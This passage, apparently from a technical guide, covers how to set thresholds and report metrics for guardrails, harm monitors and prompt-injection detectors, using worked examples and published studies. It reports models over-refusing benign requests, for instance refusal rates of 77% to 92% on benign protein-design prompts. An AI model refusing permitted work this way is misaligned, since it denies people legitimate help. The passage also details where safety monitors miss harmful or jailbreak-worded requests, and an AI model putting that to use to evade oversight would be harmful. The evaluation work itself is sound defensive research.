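and Youden's threshold, where the slope is 1, is in the wrong place. Maximising J therefore minimises cost only if a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 on a balanced benchmark, 99 when 1% of prompts are harmful, and 999 when 0.1% are.

The same assumption affects the prompts that only just reach the threshold. Their score is equally common among harmful and benign prompts, so they are as likely to be harmful as a prompt picked at random. At 1% prevalence, Youden's rule flags these prompts even though each has a 99% chance of being benign.

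In a million prompts, 10,000 of them harmful, detector A at Youden's threshold flags about 8,400 harmful prompts and 157,000 benign ones, or nearly 19 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. If a miss does less harm than 19 false alarms, the operator would do better to switch the detector off than to run it at this threshold. These figures would be unacceptable for a filter that blocks insults. They could be acceptable if a flag only sends the prompt to a second classifier, because a false alarm then does little harm, or if the guardrail screens for help with weapons that could kill thousands, because a miss could then do enormous harm.

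In the previous section's TWGuard comparison, the variant trained on balanced data without generated prompts has a J of 0.961, and TWGuard has 0.938. In a million prompts, 1% of them harmful, the variant would catch about 380 more harmful prompts than TWGuard but flag about 14,900 more benign ones, or about 40 extra false alarms for each extra catch. The variant still has the higher J because, when 1% of prompts are harmful, J rises as long as each extra catch adds fewer than 99 false alarms. The ratio of 40 is uncertain because both models flagged so few benign test prompts.

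### Maximising F1

Another common rule is to choose the threshold that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 equals 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of harmful prompts missed. The formula doesn't include true negatives, and the threshold that maximises F1 depends on prevalence.

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a single threshold is enough to reach the best possible F1 if the scores rank prompts correctly by how likely they are to be harmful. Choosing that threshold can matter as much as training the classifier. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial, highly imbalanced dataset of 100,000 examples on which the best achievable F1 was 67.5%. The best trained classifier reached 58.0% with its default threshold. Adjusting the threshold after training brought two types of classifier up to 67.5%. Logistic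 regression still reached only 56.5% at best, because a linear score could not follow the curved pattern in the data.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where the best cut-off lies. Take a score s and let the odds of harm at s be the number of harmful prompts with that score divided by the number of benign ones. F1 is highest when the classifier flags every prompt whose odds are at least

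TP / (TP + FP + FN)

with the counts taken at the optimum itself. If the score is an accurate probability, meaning that 20% of the prompts scored 0.2 really are harmful, the condition becomes simpler: flag a prompt when its score is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5.

The threshold that maximizes F1 for detector A is 0.84 when half the prompts are harmful, 2.47 when 1% are and 3.12 when 0.1% are. An operator who tunes F1 on a balanced benchmark and then deploys the detector on traffic with 1% harmful prompts will therefore flag about 198,000 benign prompts per million prompts, even more than with Youden's rule. The operator can avoid this by weighting false positives to match the expected prevalence, as in the reweighted AUPRC, before searching for the threshold that maximizes F1.

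Maximising F1 also gives misses a fixed weight relative to false alarms. If F is a detector's best achievable F1, the cut-off that reaches it also minimises the weighted total of errors when each miss counts as (2 − F)/F false alarms. At 1% prevalence, A's best F1 is 0.32 and B's is 0.43, so a miss counts as 5.2 false alarms for A and 3.6 for B. A missed prompt does the same harm in both cases, but maximising F1 gives it less weight for the detector with the higher F1. Maximising J at least gives a miss the same weight for every detector.

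This dependence on the rest of the data has odd consequences. Lipton and colleagues consider an item with a 10% chance of being positive. To maximize F1, it should be flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch. But if all the other items in a large batch have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut-off is 1/3, so the same item should not be flagged.

They also prove that a classifier with no skill, which gives every item the same score, maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. Their example is a system that chooses from 26,853 subject labels for medical articles. If the system loses the information needed to predict a rare label, tuning that label's threshold for F1 leads it to assign the label to many articles. A guardrail with a separate threshold for each category of harm could similarly flag nearly everything under the category it detects worst.

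### Stating the cost directly

An operator who can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss can minimise expected cost instead. Lipton and colleagues point out that the cut-off on the odds of harm then depends only on the costs of the two errors. The cut-off is C_fa/C_miss. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the operator flags a prompt when the odds that it is harmful are at least 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the detector's scores are not probabilities, the operator can measure TPR and FPR at each threshold, put them into the cost formula with the expected prevalence, and choose the threshold with the lowest cost.

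The next table applies the three rules to a million prompts, 1% of them harmful. Cost counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10. Flagging nothing would miss all 10,000 harmful prompts, for a cost of 100,000.

| Rule and detector | Threshold | Chance of harm at threshold | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden, A | 1.00 | 1% | 8,400 | 157,000 | 173,000 |
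| Youden, B | 1.24 | 1% | 6,500 | 107,000 | 142,000 |
| Best F1, A | 2.47 | 16% | 3,200 | 6,700 | 75,000 |
| Best F1, B | 2.86 | 22% | 3,300 | 2,100 | 69,000 |
| Lowest cost, A | 2.15 | 9% | 4,400 | 15,800 | 72,000 |
| Lowest cost, B | 2.45 | 9% | 4,100 | 7,000 | 66,000 |

When a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, both detectors at Youden's threshold are worse than no detector. F1's thresholds come close to the minimum loss because the weights they imply for a miss, 5.2 and 3.6 false alarms, happen to be fairly near ten. If a miss counted as much as 99 false alarms, Youden's thresholds would give the lowest loss.

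The choice of detector also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If each detector uses the threshold that minimizes its total harm from both kinds of error, B is better when a miss is less than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better above that. Choosing the detector with the higher maximum J would select A regardless of this ratio.

This rule requires the operator to decide how many times worse a missed harmful prompt is than a false alarm. Nobody knows this ratio, but using J or F1 also assumes one implicitly. The operator can instead start with a threshold and calculate the ratio that would justify it, which is (1 − π)/π divided by the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The slope of A's curve at threshold 2 is 7.4, so at 1% prevalence that threshold makes sense if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Many operators who could not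 have named a ratio can say whether 13 is far too high or far too low.

### The case for J in comparing judges

The best argument for J comes from a different task. Developers often use a language model as a judge, to label another model's responses as acceptable or not, and then compare models by the share of responses that violate a policy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, ask how to choose the judge. Suppose that a share x of a model's responses are violations. The share that the judge reports is

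TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + J·x

On average, the difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J. If the true rates differ by 4 percentage points, a judge with a J of 0.5 will measure an average difference of 2 points.

Unlike precision and F1, J does not change with the proportion of violations in the test set. This helps when testing judges, because violations are rare and expensive to collect, so labelled sets contain them in varying proportions. J also stays the same if the evaluator makes "safe" the positive label instead of "violating". Unlike AUROC, it needs no scores, so an evaluator can compute it for human annotators or for a language model that answers only yes or no.

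In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 labelled responses were violations. One judge caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while a stricter judge caught 47 and raised 69. The stricter judge has higher F1 and accuracy, but the more sensitive judge has a higher Youden's J, 0.61 against 0.49, and they call the sensitive judge the correct choice.

However, the formula leaves out sampling noise. The reported rate varies more by chance when the judge raises more false alarms. If both judges kept their error rates and were used to compare two models that each violate the policy about 1% of the time, the difference between the reported rates would be about 5% larger relative to its sampling error with the stricter judge, despite its lower J. At the 8.3% rate of the labelled set, this ratio would be almost the same for both judges.

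They also ran 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates were between 1% and 50%. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best in 75.2% of contests, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 61.7% for the judge with the highest F1. The judges' TPR and FPR were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Few developers choose among judges like these, and the margins might be smaller among competent ones.

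For a judge that gives scores, Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J. That is reasonable when the judge only measures rates, because a single false alarm affects no one. A guardrail acts on each prompt, and its best threshold depends on prevalence. J does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing judges across test sets but is a defect when choosing a guardrail's threshold. Collot and colleagues also warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy can have lower precision and more false alarms, and they advise checking the separate error rates.

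### J as a summary of refusals

A language model that refuses some requests and answers others is a yes/no detector, so computing its J doesn't require choosing a threshold. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design requests in matched sets of three. The requests in each set described the task in similar words, but one target protein was benign, one borderline and one dual-use (for example, a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen). The study used the refusal rate on dual-use requests as TPR and the refusal rate on benign requests as FPR. The last column of the table replaces the dual-use requests with 15 openly harmful ones.

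| Model | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J | J with openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.013 | 0.093 |

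A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, because the model may also be refusing benign requests, which lowers J. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but it refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked seventh by refusal rate. J fell by 65% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 because refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100%.

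Models that behave very differently can also have similar J values. Kimi K2.6 and Amazon Nova Pro both have values near zero, although one refuses nearly everything and the other almost nothing. A researcher would find the model that refuses nearly everything useless, while a biosecurity officer would worry about the other one.

The choice of positive class matters just as much. Nemotron 3 Super has one of the lower values of J when the positives are dual-use requests and one of the highest when they are openly harmful. The dual-use requests had a legitimate research framing, so it is debatable whether refusing one is a true positive. Weidener and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports J should state the positive class.

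### Youden's threshold in practice

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used Youden's rule to choose thresholds for three guard models they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They evaluated each model on 100 harmful and 100 benign records from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. The counts below follow from their published rates, and the last column applies those rates to traffic in which 1% of prompts are harmful.

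| Guard model | Youden's threshold | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Benign flagged, of 100 | J | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.80 | 13% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.97 | 25% |

Youden's threshold, which Kezins and colleagues describe as the optimal decision boundary, is optimal on their balanced test set if misses and false alarms are equally bad. At 1% prevalence, however, most of the flags would be wrong, even for the Llama model. A hundred benign records are also too few to set a threshold for such traffic, because one false alarm among them corresponds to nearly 10,000 in a million prompts.

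They mainly wanted to know how much of the harm a guard model can be guaranteed to catch. They fitted one or more normal distributions to the model's activations on 10,000 harmful records and calculated what share of the fitted distribution scored above each of two thresholds. One was Youden's threshold, and the other was a "pessimistic" threshold set at the lowest score of any harmful record in the test set. For BERT, the share rose from 55% at Youden's threshold to 100% at the pessimistic one. For GPT-2, it rose from 90% to 98%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same and the share was 80%.

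BERT thus had a higher J than GPT-2 but a much lower guaranteed share. The guarantee depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the actual scores. Some of the 10,000 harmful records scored 0.07 or less, below BERT's pessimistic threshold of 0.13, so its real coverage was not 100%. BERT also produced many more false positives at the pessimistic threshold, flagging 59 of the 100 benign records, compared with 6 at Youden's threshold.

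Youden's rule sometimes produces few false alarms. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, built a detector of machine-written text and compared Youden's threshold with one set to flag 1% of human-written texts. They chose both thresholds on the same mixed collection and tested them on texts from four language models. The 1% threshold flagged between 0.8% and 1.3% of human texts, while Youden's flagged between 0% and 0.2%.

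Youden's threshold was the stricter one here because the detector separated the two classes almost completely. When both classes have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the FPR at Youden's threshold depends only on the distance between the means. It is 15.9% for a distance of 2 (as with detector A), 2.3% for a distance of 4 and 0.13% for a distance of 6. The operator doesn't choose the FPR and learns it only after applying the rule.

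Youden's threshold kept the FPR low but missed more of the texts written by Google's PaLM, catching 85.7% of them where the 1% threshold caught 92.1%. J was also lower at Youden's threshold on those texts, 0.855 against 0.913, because the threshold that maximised J on the mixed collection was too high for PaLM's output. Both thresholds caught at least 99.5% of the other three models' texts. Liang and Li recommend fixing the false-positive rate when a false accusation is serious, as it is for a student suspected of cheating, because the institution can then set the threshold by the rate of false alarms it is prepared to accept.

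## Reporting detection at a fixed false-positive rate

An operator who knows how many false alarms are acceptable can fix that number and measure how many harmful prompts a detector catches within it. The true-positive rate (TPR) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of α, written TPR@FPR=α, is the highest TPR any threshold reaches while keeping the FPR at or below α. At an α of 1%, detector A has a TPR of 0.372 and detector B has 0.435. In a million prompts, 10,000 of them harmful, each detector raises 9,900 false alarms, while A catches about 3,720 harmful prompts and B catches about 4,350.

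At an α of 0.1%, A's TPR is 0.138 and B's is 0.293. A has the higher AUROC and maximum J, so an evaluator who relied on either metric would choose A, even though it catches less than half as many harmful prompts as B at this α.

*Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) describes the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate as popular with antivirus vendors, who also look for rare threats among mostly harmless material. Privacy researchers use it to rate membership-inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) credit Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with making the case for this use in 2022. An attack can have high average accuracy and still fail to identify a single record at a realistic threshold.

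### Attainable thresholds and ties

A test set with n benign prompts can only give FPRs that are multiples of 1/n. With 40 benign prompts, one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%. TPR at an α of 1% then means TPR with no false alarms, and the highest-scoring benign prompt alone determines the threshold.

Tied scores reduce the choice of thresholds further. In one version of the ten-prompt list from the discussion of AUPRC, the top prompt scores 0.9 and the other nine all score 0.1. One threshold flags only the top prompt, which is harmful, and the next flags everything. At an α of 20%, the TPR is therefore 1/3. A program that draws a straight line between those two points on the ROC curve would report 0.47. An operator could reach that rate only by flagging a random fifth of the tied prompts, so an interpolated TPR should be labeled as interpolated.

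Tied scores can reduce the TPR at a fixed FPR to zero when a language model states its own confidence. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a safety verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared this stated confidence with a score computed from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. When the model answered without reasoning, the token score gave an average TPR of 30.6% at 1% FPR, and the stated confidence gave 10.0%. The stated confidence had a TPR of 0% on five of the nine test sets, including XSTest, where the token score reached 94.9%.

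The two scores still ranked the examples similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure to the stated numbers being too coarse. If more than 1% of benign examples share the highest score, the only threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within 1% is one that flags nothing.

A similar-looking measure, FPR at 95% TPR, instead fixes the share of positives that the detector must catch and reports the share of negatives it wrongly flags. It is standard in research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. To catch 95% of harmful prompts, A has to flag 36% of benign ones and B 90%. A does much better, but no operator could block benign prompts at either rate.

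Evaluators usually choose the threshold for TPR at a fixed FPR using the same test prompts they report on. The result describes how well the detector ranks those prompts. An operator has to set the threshold before seeing new prompts, and the FPR on those prompts will differ from the target α.

### Choosing α

The number of false alarms is α times the number of benign prompts, so at the same α a large service has many more false alarms to handle than a small one. The table shows the results for a million prompts, 1% of them harmful. The last column is the chance that a user who sends 100 benign prompts a month has at least one blocked that month, which is 1 − (1 − α)¹⁰⁰ if errors are independent.

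| α | False alarms | Caught by A | Caught by B | Users blocked at least once a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 6,390 | 5,700 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 3,720 | 4,350 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 1,380 | 2,930 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 430 | 1,950 | 1% |

Even at an FPR of 1%, most regular users would have a harmless prompt blocked every month. In practice, errors are not independent, so a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who asks about malware will have many more prompts blocked than the last column shows, and most other users will have fewer.

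There is little published evidence on how many wrongful blocks users tolerate. Chu and colleagues report from their deployment that false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs, but they don't name an acceptable rate. Chegini and colleagues say that such systems often have to keep the false-positive rate below 1%, but they also don't measure what users accept.

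If people review the flags, their capacity sets the limit. Suppose they can read 5,000 flags out of each million prompts. True catches take up their time as well, so the requirement is

990,000·FPR + 10,000·TPR ≤ 5,000

This review capacity allows B an FPR of about 0.18%, at which it catches about 3,240 harmful prompts. It allows A an FPR of 0.28%, but A catches only about 2,210. Because a fixed review capacity gives each detector its own α, the fair comparison is how many harmful prompts each one catches. When harm is much rarer than 1%, correct flags use little of the review capacity, so α is close to the number of flags that reviewers can read divided by the number of prompts.

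The acceptable FPR also depends on the purpose of the test. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that medical screening tests need a very low FPR, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease may have a somewhat higher one if its TPR is very high. A guardrail that checks all traffic resembles a screening test, but one that checks only for requests for help with mass-casualty weapons may justify more false alarms.

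Although 1% and 0.1% are round numbers, the operator can check them against the relative harm of misses and false alarms, as with any other threshold. If 1% of prompts are harmful, an FPR of 1% minimizes the total harm from A's errors when a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. An FPR of 0.1% does so when a miss is only about 1.5 times as bad. Few people would say that answering a dangerous request is only slightly worse than refusing a harmless one, so an operator who still has to hold A to 0.1%, perhaps because users would otherwise leave, needs a better detector.

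### When a guard model reasons first

Guard models can write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and developers have reported that this improves accuracy. Chegini and colleagues tested whether it also helps at a low FPR. They used two tasks, classifying prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and deciding whether an answer is faithful to a given document (hallucination detection). They tested five general-purpose models from the Llama and Qwen families, three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), and several models trained for these tasks.

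Their fine-tuned safety classifier was a Llama-3-8B model trained on GuardReasoner, a dataset of safety labels with written reasoning. They tested it on four sets of prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and WildGuardTest) and five sets of model replies.

As with other guard models, the score came from the probabilities of the two verdict tokens, which they read either straight away or after the model had finished its reasoning. The averages over the nine test sets, weighted by size, were as follows:

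| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| TPR at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Reasoning improved accuracy, but at the threshold used to measure accuracy, the reasoning classifier flagged 15.3% of safe examples. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, its recall fell from 76.9% to 13.8%, about a third of the same classifier's recall without reasoning. On the four sets of prompts alone, recall at this limit was 19% to 27% with reasoning and 42% to 63% without it. The gap narrowed as the limit rose, and at 5% the classifier did better with reasoning on two of the nine sets.

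AUROC would have led an evaluator to the right choice here, but it doesn't always do so. Lynx-8B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, had an AUROC of 0.888 with reasoning and 0.795 without it on questions about medical research papers. At 1% FPR, however, it caught more hallucinations without reasoning (28.0%) than with it (20.6%).

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to polarised scores. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for misclassified examples. Without reasoning, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and misclassified examples had less extreme scores. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, this probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Averaged over all false positives, it rose steadily.

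Reasoning must have moved some benign examples above harmful ones, as well as polarising the scores. If it had only pushed every score towards 0 or 1 without changing their order, the ROC curve and the TPR at every FPR would have stayed the same (unless rounding created ties). The rising averages are weak evidence of this reordering, because they include only examples that ended as false positives, which had to finish with high scores.

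Better evidence comes from the score distributions for QwQ-32B, where more safe examples had extremely high scores after reasoning. Results for the untuned Llama-3-8B suggest how accuracy can still improve. Without reasoning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and introduced 63 new errors. A reasoning model can thus make fewer mistakes overall, but if it is very confident in the remaining ones, a strict threshold has to be set above their scores and will miss many harmful examples.

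As a remedy, they favour averaging the scores from the two modes with equal weight. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, a hallucination test set, TPR at 1% FPR was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged scores. CovidQA is an exception to the main finding, since reasoning helped there even at a low FPR.

On the safety sets, averaging brought smaller gains. Qwen2.5-14B had a TPR of 30.4% with reasoning, 32.6% without and 33.9% for the average, and the average's accuracy stayed close to that of the reasoning version. For Qwen2.5-32B, however, the average had a TPR of 33.0%, lower than the 36.1% without reasoning. The paper does not report averaging for the fine-tuned classifier, where the loss from reasoning was largest. Averaging also requires running both modes, which takes more compute than running the model without reasoning.

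With reasoning enabled, telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its TPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still did better without reasoning.

### Matching the false-alarm rate of a yes/no detector

A language model's refusals give only one operating point, so an evaluator can't adjust them to an FPR of 1%. Instead, the evaluator can adjust the other detector to match the refusals' FPR. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this for 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 1,712 harmful and 536 benign requests reworded to disguise whether they were harmful.

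Comparing detectors at their own thresholds would be misleading, because any detector catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall. Detector A at a threshold of 1 catches far more harmful prompts than detector B at a threshold of 3, but it also flags more than a hundred times as many benign ones. When A's threshold is adjusted to match B's false-positive rate, B catches nearly twice as many harmful prompts as A.

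Latent Guard, one of the detectors in the study, shows the same problem with real data. It measures whether a model's activations are more like those for harmful or for harmless examples, averaged over layers. Mishra and colleagues tested it at its published threshold on harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording. The share of harmful requests missed plus the share of harmless ones flagged was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the language model. J is 1 minus this sum, so it was only 0.04 to 0.22, where guessing gives 0. For some models Latent Guard mostly missed harmful requests. For others it mostly flagged harmless ones, which an evaluator would have mistaken for success by looking only at the share of harmful requests caught.

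The median model refused 4.5% of benign requests and 32% of harmful ones. At the matched false-positive rate, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful requests when it used the activations at the last token before the reply begins. It caught more than the refusals did in 12 of the 15 models and was clearly worse in none. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, smaller than the difference between the two medians. When Latent Guard used the activations at the end of the user's request instead, it caught 23% and did worse than the refusals in 13 models.

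What the gain consists of matters as much as its size. At the same number of false alarms, a detector can beat the refusals only by catching harmful requests that count as answered. If r is the share of harmful requests that the model refused, the gain is

(1 − r) × (share of answered requests flagged) − r × (share of refused requests missed)

At the median, Latent Guard flagged 18% of the harmful requests that models answered, adding 12 points, and missed 6% of those they refused, subtracting 2. But a request counted as answered whenever the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals. In an audit of 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals in different words, so much of the gain may be an improvement on the phrase list rather than on the models' actual behaviour. The audit sampled from all requests counted as answered,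 and the mix could differ among those Latent Guard flagged.

The score that beat the refusals also tracked whether each model refused. When two models disagreed about a request, the score tended to be higher for the one that refused. Among 38 combinations of detector, training set and token position, every one that clearly beat the refusals did this. Such a detector can pick up a tendency to refuse that a yes/no refusal doesn't show, but it is a poor safeguard against harmful requests that the model has no tendency to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained model, caught 40% of harmful requests at the matched false-positive rate without access to the other models' activations.

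Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate (FPR) also depends on which benign prompts are used to match the rates. When the threshold was set using all benign requests, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class had a true-positive rate 2 percentage points lower than that of the models' refusals. When the threshold was set using only harmless requests with alarming words, the probe's true-positive rate was 47 points higher. But at that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wording, while the models refused 4% of them. Anyone reporting that two detectors have the same FPR therefore needs to specify which benign prompts it was measured on.

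### Reporting several points

TPR at a single FPR describes only one point on the ROC curve, and a modest change in α can reverse a ranking. The ROC curves of A and B cross at an FPR of 2.3%, so B has the higher TPR at 1% FPR and A has the higher TPR at 5%. Reporting TPR at both rates, and preferably at 0.1% as well, lets readers use the figure closest to their own FPR limit.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, report TPR at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR. Prompt injections are texts that try to override the instructions a language model has been given. They trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on new prompts from the same sources and on three outside collections:

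- HarmBench requests mixed with ordinary instructions
- injection attempts mixed with hard negatives
- a standard injection benchmark

The detectors included a logistic regression on word frequencies (TF-IDF), the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and combinations of these with handwritten rules for suspicious phrasing. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts. For each outside collection, the table shows the detector with the best macro-F1 and another detector that did better at a 1% false-positive rate.

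| Test prompts | Detector | Macro-F1 | TPR at 1% | TPR at 5% | TPR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| HarmBench | RoBERTa with rules | 0.750 | 45.6% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Hard negatives | TF-IDF | 0.808 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| Hard negatives | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Standard | Text embeddings with rules | 0.730 | 6.3% | 23.6% | 41.0% |
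| Standard | RoBERTa with rules | 0.637 | 11.8% | 30.5% | 47.6% |

On the HarmBench and standard sets, the rival is ahead at all three FPRs, so the choice of α hardly matters. On the hard negatives, DeBERTa leads at 1% and 5%, but TF-IDF leads at 10%. Reporting results at only one of these rates would hide this change in ranking.

Akinrele and Gowda conclude that good ranking does not guarantee good detection at a low FPR. The standard set gives little support for this, because RoBERTa with rules also has the higher AUROC there, 0.812 against 0.803. Its macro-F1 is low partly because they set the macro-F1 threshold on prompts from the training sources, and it suited the new prompts badly. This does not affect the TPRs, which they read directly off each test set's ROC curve.

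No detector was best on every collection. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner used without retraining, caught 33.3% of injections at 5% FPR on the standard set, more than either detector in the table, but only 0.3% on the hard negatives.

The hard-negative results are also very noisy. Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector three times on different splits of the training data. DeBERTa's TPR at 5% FPR averaged 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.9 points, so at least one of the three values must have been below 28% and another above 81%. DeBERTa's lead over TF-IDF at that FPR is only 5.5 points, so the data do not show which is better.

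Small test sets also make TPR at a low FPR noisy. At 1% FPR, the 339 hard negatives allow three false alarms, while the test set from the training sources allows none because it has only 40 benign prompts. One combined detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on that set but a TPR of zero at 1% FPR in all three runs. When no false alarms are allowed, TPR is zero if a single benign prompt scores at least as high as every harmful one. Reporting TPR at several FPRs shows whether a result depends on one such prompt, but a precise estimate at a very low FPR requires more benign prompts.

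### Partial areas

The partial area under the ROC curve covers only FPRs from 0 to α, and dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. Because it uses every threshold within the limit, it depends less on the exact score of one benign prompt than the TPR at a single FPR does.

The raw area is hard to read. Up to an FPR of 10%, a random detector has an area of 0.005 and a perfect one 0.1, as *Complex Networks and the Drug Repositioning Problem* (2026) points out. That work uses a correction by McClish, which rescales the area so that random is 0.5 and perfect is 1:

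corrected area = ½ · (1 + (area − α²/2) / (α − α²/2))

A partial area still requires a choice of α, which can change which detector scores higher. Averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, A's TPR is 0.59 and B's is 0.55, but up to 1%, A's is 0.26 and B's is 0.37. Nine tenths of the range from 0 to 10% lies above 1%, so an operator with a limit of 1% learns little from the wider area. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* describes an alternative that weights each part of the curve by 1/FPR, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same total weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

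Partial areas can also include operating points that are too strict to be useful. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) shows that these points can reverse a comparison, and proposes counting only the region with a low enough FPR and a high enough TPR. Suppose an operator can accept an FPR of up to 5% but must catch more than half of the harmful prompts. B has a slightly larger ordinary partial area up to 5%, with an average TPR of 0.49 against 0.48 for A. But B's lead comes entirely from FPRs below 2.3%, where both detectors catch less than half of the harmful prompts. A catches more at every operating point that meets both requirements.

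## Setting the threshold on separate data

An operator has to set a guardrail's threshold before seeing the prompts it will screen. To imitate this, an evaluator needs three sets of labelled prompts, and fits the detector on the training split, sets the threshold on the calibration split, and measures the resulting TPR and FPR on the test split. The FPR on the test split is called the realised FPR, to distinguish it from the target FPR.

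Choosing the threshold on the same prompts used to measure performance makes the detector look better than it is. Even with separate splits, the actual false-positive rate differs from the target by an amount that depends on how many benign prompts were used to choose the threshold.

### The procedure

1. Group the prompts into families and put each family entirely into one split. A family is any set of prompts with a common origin, such as near-duplicates, paraphrases of one request or fillings of one template.
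2. Train the detector and choose all its settings on the training split.
3. Write down the rule for the threshold before looking at any calibration scores.
4. Score the calibration split, apply the rule, and freeze the threshold together with the detector.
5. Run the frozen detector once on the test split, and report the counts behind its TPR and FPR.

Families matter because related prompts get similar scores. Nearly half of the harmful prompts in Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese collection are variants that a language model wrote. If one variant is in the training split and another in the test split, the detector may recognise the second from the first, which would make its TPR higher than on a new attack. A detector also gives unusually low scores to benign prompts it trained on, so calibrating the threshold on those prompts sets it too low and makes the realised FPR too high.

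*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a calibration pool built with these precautions. It contains 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The pool leaves out exact duplicates and anything that matches the training data exactly or approximately. Each monitor's threshold is the score at which it flags 1% of the pool.

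A rule that only limits the FPR needs no harmful prompts for calibration, so the evaluator can keep all of them for training and testing. Youden's rule, maximum F1 and lowest cost need both harmful and harmless prompts.

Freezing a threshold works only if the detector gives the same prompt the same score each time. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested guard models on instructions to kitchen robots. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, produced scores so close to 1 that its 1% threshold lay within 10⁻⁸ of 1. With one of its two policies, three runs disagreed on 11 of 51 openly harmful instructions, so Karne and Balaji took the majority verdict.

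If an evaluator moves the threshold after a disappointing test result, the test split becomes calibration data, and the new threshold's rates need to be measured on fresh data.

### What happens without a calibration split

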